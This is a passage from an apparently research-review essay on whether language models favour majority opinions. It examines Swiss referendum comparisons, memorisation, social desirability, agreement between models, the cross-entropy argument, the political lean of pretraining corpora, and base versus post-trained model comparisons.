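The models' training data probably included news coverage of many of these votes, and the prompts included each vote's title and date. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for the comparison with the popular vote.

The close votes are the best reason to suspect that some models recalled the results. A summary of a proposal that won by 50.4% to 49.6% gives almost no clue to the result, while a news report states it. A model that merely shared the public's leanings should do much worse on close votes than on decisive ones, and most of the eight models did. But GPT-5.4 and Claude matched 12 of the 13 close votes. They were also the most consistent across German, French, Italian and Romansh, giving the same answer in every language on 98% and 94% of the votes. Either recall or settled views would produce that consistency.

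One way to check for memorisation is to look at votes held after a model's release. Command A agreed with the public on 80% of votes before its release and 75% after, and Llama on 75% and 62.5%. Barmettler takes the lack of a significant drop as evidence against pure memorisation. But each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote moves its score by 12.5 points. Together they matched the public 11 times out of 16, and coin flips would do at least as well about one time in ten. These figures also aren't evidence about GPT-5.4 and Claude, the models with the suspicious scores.

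The parties' recommendations are fixed, so a model that reproduced every result would agree most with whichever party had been on the winning side most often. The study is therefore wrong to claim that remembering a result doesn't determine which party's recommendation a vote will match. It uses this claim to argue that even perfect recall would not explain why the models agreed most with centrist parties. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the public once in 48 votes, so its agreement with each party is almost the same as that party's record of winning. Recall is a weaker explanation for the models with lower scores.

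Some models' votes also changed with the language of the booklet, even though the Swiss majority on each proposal stayed the same. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Since voters approved only 22 of the 48 proposals, it could have agreed with the public on at most about 52% of them in Italian, compared with 73% in German. Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh prompts.

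### A model's own view and its estimate of the majority

If models side with the public because they have learned what most people think, their own answers should match their estimates of the majority view, and those estimates should be accurate. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) collected data on both predictions in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. For each of 4,407 statements, they asked 35 models whether they agreed with it and whether most other people would. They put the same questions to 2,046 online workers, with about 23 people rating each statement.

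The models' own answers differed from their predictions of the majority answer only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying that 80% of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree (12 did and 9 didn't).

The answers could have matched so often for several reasons. A model could be adopting the view it predicts is most common, or it could be predicting that other people share its own. It could also be judging whether the statement sounds right and using that judgment for both questions. The 10% figure is compatible with all three explanations, but only in the first is the majority's opinion the reason for the model's answer.

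Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority. The combined score averaged 72%, and the two parts were nearly equal for most models, so a typical model sided with the majority on roughly seven statements in ten. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. People have a slight advantage because their own answers help form the majority, but the results held under an alternative scoring method meant to account for this.

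This result counts against the idea that models are unusually good at giving the majority's answer, since an ordinary person gave it more reliably than most of them did. But many of the models, such as Llama 2 and Claude 3, are several generations old. Raters also classed 1,602 of the statements as facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, and many of the remaining 2,805 are proverbs or advice rather than subjects of political disagreement.

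The study also found that models' answers were concentrated but not very accurate. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, even on statements that divided people. A model could also misjudge what most people thought even when it agreed with them. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability of agreeing that experience is imperative to run a country, but only a 40% probability that most people would agree. Among people, 86% agreed and 95% expected others to agree.

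When models estimate public opinion, they can also predict a majority that doesn't exist. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used model responses that Cen and other researchers had collected almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each prompt asked what percentage of voters would view a candidate favourably or unfavourably. Polls showed the public almost evenly split on Kamala Harris, but all nine model configurations in the comparison overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Internet access did not reliably make the estimates more accurate.

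For Donald Trump, the errors were smaller and went in both directions, depending on the poll, so partisan bias does not fully explain them. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of varied coverage of Trump to learn from, while Harris had become a candidate only months before. The researchers also had to exclude models that refused to make predictions, which may have been the more cautious ones.

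These predictions about voters show a limit on how well a model could follow the majority, even if it tried. A model that adopted its own estimate of voters' opinions would have been confidently favourable towards Harris, when the public was divided about her. The predictions don't show what the models would have said about Harris if asked for their own view.

### Moderate answers and socially approved answers

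In March 2026 the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that AI may have the opposite political effect to social media. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his article used data from the Cooperative Election Study to support the view that social media is populist and polarising, while AI favours elite and technocratic opinion. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that the main finding was that AI systems tend to nudge users back towards the political centre. UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis questionable at best and reports that it labelled ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek centre-left and Grok centre-right.

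If the finding is right, it suggests that models lean towards moderate positions, which are not necessarily majority positions. Burn-Murdoch also describes the chatbots' stances as closer to those of experts, who can favour a policy that most people reject. In addition, Grok and ChatGPT fall on opposite sides of the centre, which would not happen if every model reproduced the median of the same public.

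A model can match a population's average without giving an answer that many people give. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), earlier research found that simulated surveys came close to the public's average responses but did not reproduce the true range of positions. On the polarised version of the car-ban question, the average response is 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). A model that always answered "agree" (2) would be fairly close to that average, although only 15% of people give that answer.

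Social desirability is another rival explanation. In surveys of people, it means giving the answer that others will approve of instead of one's real opinion. Approved answers are often popular too, so a model that favours them will often give the majority answer even if popularity itself has no effect on its choice.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and gun regulation. The models answered as 5,441 simulated Americans, the same number as in the real sample. On sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B often gave the same socially favoured answer for almost all the simulated people. GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical answers for all of them on racial diversity and drug addiction, where real people's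 answers varied much more.

Llama 3.1 70B made a different error on questions about refugees, health insurance and income inequality. It chose both the most approved and the least approved options too often, while real people were more likely to choose a neutral one such as "no change". This is evidence against a bias towards the median, which would have made neutral answers too common.

Experiments with question wording give some support to the social desirability account. When Chapala and colleagues made the questions more neutral and asked what "this respondent" would think, the models relied less on approved answers and came closer to the real distributions. The public's majority answer was the same under both wordings, so a model that simply followed the majority would have given the same answers to both. But a preamble promising that nobody would judge the answers, a standard technique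 with human respondents, made the models' answers more uniform. This suggests that the models' tendency to give approved answers probably isn't much like a person's fear of disapproval.

The simulated sample differed from the real one because the researchers drew each characteristic independently, so party, ideology and church attendance could combine in ways that are rare among real people. Their default settings also made each model's output deterministic, which can make answers more concentrated, but more random sampling improved the match only slightly.

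### When models agree with each other

Another possibility is that models share a consensus of their own. In the Swiss study, leading models from different families showed 92.3% agreement with each other on the Smartvote measure, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) made a similar comparison with ordinary readers in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance in each of 120 web documents where people had highlighted passages for their own purposes.

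When two readers each selected 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, they had 4.1 in common. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common. Sentence position and length account for some of the overlap. After an adjustment for both, the readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. These two models are unusually alike, but across all 153 pairs of models, the median agreement above chance was still 2.3 times that of two readers.

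Population-consensus bias predicts high agreement between models. Models with the full bias would agree with each other more than people do, and more than they agree with people. On the original car-ban question, where residents split 60–40, two residents chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes agrees with a random resident 60% of the time, and with another such model every time.

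A better test is whether a model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. If 60% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while two random people agree 52% of the time. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's comparison, only 4 of the 18 models agreed with readers more often than readers agreed with each other, and sampling error could explain the difference in all four cases. Whatever the other 14 models have in common is probably not the readers' consensus.

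Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, shared about 0.7 more sentences with a typical reader than expected by chance. A selection based on the other readers' consensus would have shared only about 0.8 more than chance. Readers disagree so much about what to highlight that even knowing the majority's choices perfectly does little to help predict one person's.

Highlighting is very different from voting or answering a survey. The models ranked sentences by importance, while a reader might mark a passage to quote it or find it again. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement among several models as evidence that they have found the public's view.

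### Which majorities models follow

The best evidence that models lean toward the majority comes from comparisons with Swiss voters, mainly on votes that were not close. Six models matched the public on an average of 84% of decisive votes and 55% of close ones, the latter little better than chance. These averages exclude GPT-5.4 and Claude because recall may have raised their scores the most. Always voting no would have matched at most 74% of the decisive votes, so the six models had some tendency to side with large majorities.

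The evidence that models give the majority answer is less direct for the American public. The OpinionQA comparison linked an early model to the most common views of liberals and moderates, and the Harris predictions show that later models could misjudge the electorate as a whole. The evidence is weaker still for countries whose majorities differ from those of the West. Majorities in the United States and Russia disagree on the question about democracy and the economy, so no single default answer could match both.

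The more evenly the public is split on a question, the less it matters which answer a model favors compared with how consistently it gives that answer. If the split is 51–49, a model that always gives the majority answer overstates support for it by 49 percentage points, while one that always gives the minority answer overstates support for that answer by 51.

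## What pretraining contributes

When a model favours the majority's answer, the simplest explanation is that most authors in its pretraining text gave that answer too. This could explain why the model leans towards the majority. It explains less well why the model gives the majority answer more often than those authors did, because pretraining penalises a model for assigning an answer more probability than its frequency in the text.

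### What next-token training rewards

At each position in the text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is the cross-entropy. Suppose the same passage about the car ban recurs many times, followed by "yes" in a share p of cases and by "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss there is

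L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p, and the loss rises on either side. With more than two answers, the loss equals the entropy of the text's own distribution plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's distribution is identical to it. The best possible base model therefore reproduces the split in its text. If the text is 60% yes, the losses are:

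| Model's probability of yes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.696 |
| 95% | 1.229 |
| 99% | 1.848 |
| 100% | infinite |

When pretraining data splits 60–40 in favor of "yes", small errors barely increase the loss, so a real base model might well assign "yes" 50% or 70% instead of 60%. Near-certainty increases the loss much more, and a model that assigned "yes" 100% would have an infinite loss the first time an author wrote "no". Pretraining on this split should therefore not produce a model that answers "yes" every time it is sampled, though the model would still always answer "yes" under greedy decoding.

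In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions to test whether they match the frequencies of answers in their training text. Half the solutions were correct, and the other half followed one consistent false rule. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters assigned 49% to 51% of the probability to the correct solutions, almost exactly their share of the text. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. These percentages count how often the false solution ranked higher, so they show that the model tends to favor the more common answer, but not whether it gives that answer more probability than its share of the text.

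Models did not match the frequencies in their training text when the wrong solutions were unpredictable. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, although they made up half the text. Pretraining might similarly exaggerate support for a popular policy by a few percentage points if supporters all use the same argument while opponents each have their own. This is a guess, since nobody has run this experiment on opinions.

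Divided opposition matters more under greedy decoding. Suppose 40% of authors want to ban cars and the other 60% split evenly between a congestion charge, more parking and no change. The ban is the most likely answer at 40%, so greedy decoding would return it every time, even though most authors prefer something else.

Large base models seem to be well calibrated on questions of fact, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that if a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss just by being less confident, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. When they sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under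 a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports worse calibration after instruction tuning.

Calibration is a weaker property than matching the split on each question, however. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 70% on two questions, while authors split 90–10 on one and 50–50 on the other. The model's average is correct even though it gets the split wrong on both questions. Also, the theory applies to text that resembles the training data, and a multiple-choice survey is an unusual kind of document. This may be why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' census answers were nearly even once they balanced the option order.

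### Whose split the text contains

The people who write training text are not a representative sample of the public, and if the minority writes more, its view can become the majority view in the text. Suppose residents favour the car ban by 60% to 40%, but each opponent writes three times as many posts about it as each supporter. There would then be 120 posts against the ban for every 60 in favour, so an ideal base model would answer yes a third of the time when sampled, and would always answer no under greedy decoding.

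People who feel strongly tend to write more, and journalists, campaigners and academics write for a living. Popular pages get copied, old ones stay online after opinions change, and developers then filter the text for quality. The prompt further narrows whose writing the model imitates, because the model predicts what follows that context. A question in the style of a cycling forum should get an answer typical of that forum.

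US Supreme Court cases allow a direct comparison between the opinions in pretraining documents and those of the public. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a survey covering 32 cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, at least 1,500 Americans said whether they agreed with the court. The researchers then searched open pretraining corpora for documents relevant to each case and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the court's decision. They also asked eight post-trained models for their own view 30 times per case.

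Across the 32 cases, the answers of two OLMo models correlated with the stance of Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with public opinion. Of the eight models, only T0 and Llama 3 70B correlated significantly with any surveyed group, T0 with the public as a whole and Llama with Democrats.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can follow its training text where that text and the public disagree, but it has two weaknesses. First, a high correlation with a corpus doesn't show that a model learned from it. GPT-4o also correlated more strongly with the open corpora than with the survey, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Second, Xu and colleagues averaged the document scores for each case, so a corpus split equally between strong support and strong opposition scores the same as one made up entirely of neutral documents.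 The study can therefore show which way a corpus leans, but not whether a model exaggerates the lean.

### The politics of open training corpora

In a broader study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much political text is in the training data of the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families, and whether it leans left or right. They drew uniform random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. They sampled Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data the same way and used all of its DPO data. Two mid-sized language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

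| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
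| Olmo 3 DPO data | preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents are a small part of every dataset, and left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in all of them. The post-training data contain less political content but lean further left. The true skew may be larger, because on news articles rated by people, the classifier that labeled the documents found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

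To rely less on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 news outlets whose political leaning they knew. In Dolma 3, 85% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so equal numbers of documents from each outlet would have given 79%. The check therefore adds only a little evidence of a skew.

The researchers then compared the corpora with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the political documents as supporting or opposing each policy. The score for an issue was (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. The researchers scored the models using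 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement, varying the wording and the instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

Models' scores correlated strongly with those of their training data, at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 between the SFT version and its SFT data, and 0.93 after preference training. It was 0.88 for Falcon's base model. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because so many of its answers were invalid. Two of the three base models thus already showed the strong correlation. Olmo's later versions took the same side as its base model on every issue, though more or less strongly.

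Ceron and colleagues describe the correlation between models' stances and their pretraining corpora as associative, not causal. If it is causal, pretraining supplies much of the direction of a model's opinions. But the corpora are so similar that the correlation cannot show that a model took its stances from its own corpus. The corpora's scores correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. Since Falcon's stances correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.88, they must correlate with The Pile at 0.84 or higher, although Falcon was not trained on The Pile. Every corpus may reflect the same web, and every model may have learned from it. The labelling model may also share the leanings of the models under study. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change the balance of a corpus, train a new model on it and see whether the model's opinions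 changed.

Eight issues are also very few. The 95% confidence interval for the Olmo base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

A correlation also can't measure how concentrated a model's answers are. Suppose 55%, 60% and 65% of the documents in a corpus support three policies, and a model supports them in 80%, 90% and 100% of its answers. The correlation is 1, although the model overstates support by 25 to 35 points. In RefinedWeb, 79% of the documents that took a side on environmental protection supported it. A base model that matched those documents would oppose it about one time in five.

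Finally, the study didn't include a survey of the public, so the skew could explain partisan lean at least as easily as population-consensus bias.

### How often a model has read about something

Models may learn what is popular from how often it comes up. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this by indexing all 7.4 trillion tokens of the Olmo training corpus and counting how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared, including under other names. To choose these, they randomly sampled 5,000 of each type and kept the 200 most and 200 least frequent.

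Two post-trained Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then rated each entity's popularity. In the direct method, the model gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000. In the pairwise method, it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. The table shows how closely each ranking followed the number of mentions in the corpus, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It also includes Wikipedia page views as an outside measure of popularity.

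| Ranking | All entities | Least frequent half | Most frequent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, direct | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, direct | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The first column makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Because the sample contains only the two extremes, a model that could tell famous entities from obscure ones but ranked them at random within each group would score 0.75. The correlations in the other two columns are more informative, and they are weak to moderate.

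Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations don't establish this, because all of them are with exposure. The correlations show that the larger model's pairwise ranking is closer to exposure than Wikipedia's ranking is, but the conclusion also depends on how closely the models' rankings match Wikipedia's, which the study doesn't report. The study does establish that models can learn a rough estimate of fame that tracks how often their training text mentions something.

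Exposure to an entity doesn't measure support for it, because an entity gains exposure whenever someone names it, whether they like it or not. If campaigners write thousands of pages attacking the car ban, the model becomes more familiar with the ban, but more of the text opposes it. The models were also estimating what is popular with other people, not giving their own preferences. To study opinions, a researcher would have to count the documents that support and oppose each position, as Ceron and colleagues did, and compare the counts with both the model's own answers and its estimates of public opinion. Mozafari and colleagues leave claims and topics to future work.

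### Stock answers in base models

Assistants repeat themselves a lot, which is puzzling if base models match their training text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the repetition is already latent in the base model and that post-training brings it out.

Researchers sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time, from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end of post-training. Much of the similarity therefore precedes preference training, but the test left out the base models, so it doesn't show whether the similarity also precedes fine-tuning. Responses to the same request will also be somewhat similar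 because they share a subject, and the requests came from a set already known to produce repetitive answers.

In the next experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they would test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still clearly favoured certain metaphors on most topics. It tended to compare time to a river and doubt to a shadow, although neither comparison was in the added metaphors.

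They then added one metaphor per topic to the fine-tuning data. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of responses, depending on the topic. When the metaphor used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Comparing time to a sandwich, or hope to ice cream, had no effect. A single example could therefore strengthen an existing favourite but not create a new one.

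Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but cannot introduce it. Their results are less absolute, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from between five and seven copies. Real fine-tuning datasets are far larger and may express the same opinion many times. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning needs more examples to establish a new favourite than to strengthen an existing one, so developers could still install opinions that were rare in the pretraining text.

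The most direct evidence comes from base models. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time", followed by the start of a sentence, the Llama base model gave varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of responses, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Responses on other topics were less uniform, with the most common image appearing in 16% to 56% of them.

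This may follow from the cross-entropy argument, although at first it looks like a violation of it. A base model should match the text that follows a particular context. Helpful, conventional writing probably contains more conventional metaphors than writing in general, so a prompt that resembles it should get a narrower set of answers. Changing the examples in the prompt had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of Llama's answers compared time to a river, but only 27% did after three less conventional ones.

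Pretraining could lead to over-concentrated opinions in the same way. Authors overall might favour the car ban by 60% to 40%, while those who write like a polite adviser favour it by 90% to 10%. A base model imitating such an adviser would favour the ban nine times in ten and still match its training text perfectly. Post-training would only need to make that style the default. No one has shown that advice-like text is this lopsided on contested questions, and this mechanism would favour whatever advisers say, which may not be what most people think.

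Some of the concentration in the experiment came from the sampling method, which kept only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability. When the researchers turned this off for their fine-tuned model, the favourite image's average share fell from 39% to 30%. Developers also increasingly include assistant-style text in pretraining, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, so a base model that responds to "Happy to help" may have learned this from other assistants.

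The study has no human answers to compare with the models' metaphors, so people might also usually call time a river or a thief. The most common metaphor differed between models and sometimes changed after post-training. Fortier and colleagues report that, in a preliminary analysis, corpus frequency alone did not predict which metaphor a model would use most. The study is therefore evidence that a base model's answers can be highly concentrated in the right context, but it does not show that the model's most common answer is also the most common among people or even in its training text.

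### Swapping instruction data between models

Comparing a base model with its assistant shows what changed, but the result may depend on the particular pair. A better way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to give the same instruction data to different base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call their version of this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

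They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They then compared the models' scores across these biases to see whether the scores were more alike for models with the same pretrained parent or for models with the same instruction data.

The parent model mattered more than the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups, grouping the models by parent scored 0.10, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, and grouping them at random scored 0.01. The same pattern appeared among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. These scores support the ranking of the two causes, but 0.10 is low, which means that models with the same parent still differed a great deal.

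The clearest result concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test, where positive scores mean more bias, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on their usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo versions still scored below zero and most T5 versions still scored above it. The direction of the bias therefore depended on the base model, even though the bias was barely measurable before fine-tuning. Similarly, a base model whose answers seem to favor no opinion may still determine which opinion the fine-tuned assistant expresses.

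"Pretraining" here covers every difference between the parent models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the text's effect on the biases. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change, although the Llama and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. None of the new combinations included preference training.

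Cognitive biases also differ from opinions in that they can be measured against a correct or consistent answer, whereas the only reference for a contested question is how the population splits. A version of the experiment for opinions would need survey questions with known answers from a defined population, asked with the options in balanced order. It would also need parent models that favour different answers. Existing models may not differ enough because the stances in open corpora agree so closely, so researchers might have to train two models of the same design on text with opposite leanings. The instruction datasets would have to differ in the opinions they contain, or in how decisively those opinions are expressed.

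The analysis would have to change as well, because grouping models by overall similarity mixes direction with concentration. Suppose the experiment gave these shares of yes answers to the car question:

| Parent | Base model | After cautious instruction data | After decisive instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Second parent | 40% | 35% | 5% |

The parent model determines which answer leads, but the size of the lead depends on the instruction data. A similarity analysis would group the models by parent and attribute the bias to pretraining, even though the decisive data raised the first parent's lead for yes from 20 points to 90. Adding preference training as a further treatment, with and without each instruction dataset, would show whether it widens the lead again or reverses it.

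## Base models and their post-trained versions compared

A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pretraining, so if they answer the same questions differently, the cause must be either post-training or the way the researcher asked. This matched-pair design holds architecture, size and pretraining text fixed, unlike a comparison of OLMo with T5.

The design's main weakness is that the two versions usually need different prompts. A base model continues text, so a researcher might present a survey question as part of an interview transcript and let the model supply the next line. A post-trained model usually takes its prompt in a chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. These differences alone can change the answers. For example, adding "Sure! Happy to help." to the prompt made a base model's metaphors far more uniform.

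One remedy is to test both versions in both formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. When each version received its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a win-loss ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received the same plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format therefore explained part of the base models' lead, but most of it remained.

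Games differ from opinion questions, and base models didn't lead in all of them. In single-round games, post-trained models won 4.1 comparisons for every one that base models won. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the textbook solution, which people also tended to follow in those games.

A matched pair also shows only the combined effect of everything the developer did after pretraining. Separating the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training requires intermediate checkpoints.

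### One-sided answers and two-sided answers

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In 2024 they hypothesised that current alignment techniques can reduce this property. They argued that post-training lacks pretraining's incentive to match how often answers appear in text. Earlier OpinionQA results for OpenAI's models were consistent with this hypothesis.

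They tested the hypothesis on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, using token probabilities. They compared answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. As a control, they shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the distribution just as concentrated but scrambles which answers are most likely. The table compares the models with American respondents, whose own answers had an average entropy of 0.99 (not rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Each cell gives the base model first and the post-trained model second.

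| Pair | Distance | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.50 | 1.38, 1.15 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.62 | 1.38, 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.66 | 1.20, 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.67 | 1.19, 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.61 | 1.40, 0.81 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.59 | 1.24, 0.76 |

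Every base model answered more like Americans than its post-trained version did, and the same was true for Japanese and German respondents. The only exception was on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-3.5 answered more like people than the older OpenAI model did. Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that those two models were a base model and its post-trained version.

The shuffled distances help to show whether the post-trained models were further from people because their answers were more concentrated or because they favoured the wrong answers. In all six comparisons, the gap between the two versions was at least as large after shuffling. If post-training had mainly made the models favour the wrong answers, shuffling should have narrowed the gap, because it scrambles both versions' answers equally. The post-trained models' extra concentration is therefore enough to explain why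 they were further from people. This is a rough control, and Sorensen and colleagues concluded only that entropy accounts for some of the similarity between models and people.

The base models had the opposite fault: their answers were more evenly spread than people's. Some of their advantage may come from this even spread rather than knowledge of public opinion, an objection Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised about earlier surveys. The researchers varied the example answers in the prompt but not the order of the options, so a bias toward certain option letters could also have affected the results.

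*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared written answers to 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The researchers drew five responses per question and had GPT-4 label each one as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's responses took one side, while most of Llama 2 Chat's presented both. Llama 2 Chat's responses were also about eleven times as long, and its five responses to the same question usually took the same stance.

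Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable answers in a single response. Suppose 100 people ask about the car ban. A base model that matches the residents will argue for the ban to about 60 of them and against it to about 40. An assistant that always presents both sides will give all 100 much the same response. An entropy measure will count this lack of variety between responses as a loss, but every reader now sees the minority's view, whereas only about 40 of the base model's readers did.

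Readers can no longer tell from the responses how many people hold each view, because a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split can produce the same balanced essay. "Both" is also not the majority's answer, so a model that always gives it has highly concentrated answers but doesn't have population-consensus bias. A survey that accepts only yes or no would miss this, because it would force the model to pick a side.

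Lake and colleagues found little sign that Llama 2 Chat left out useful content. The material missing from its responses to a separate set of open-ended questions tended to be unhelpful. Showing the base model three examples of assistant-style answers also made it more consistent, so some of the change didn't require further training. However, the models are small and old, and the sampling temperature of 0.5 favoured consistency. Some of the questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, are also poor tests of how a model handles differences of opinion.

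### Emulation and estimation

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that studies disagree about how well models simulate public opinion because they test two different tasks. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 four-option questions about economic issues, which Pew asked Americans in 2019. Each model answered for the public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, people who were very liberal, people who were very conservative, Protestants and people with upper incomes.

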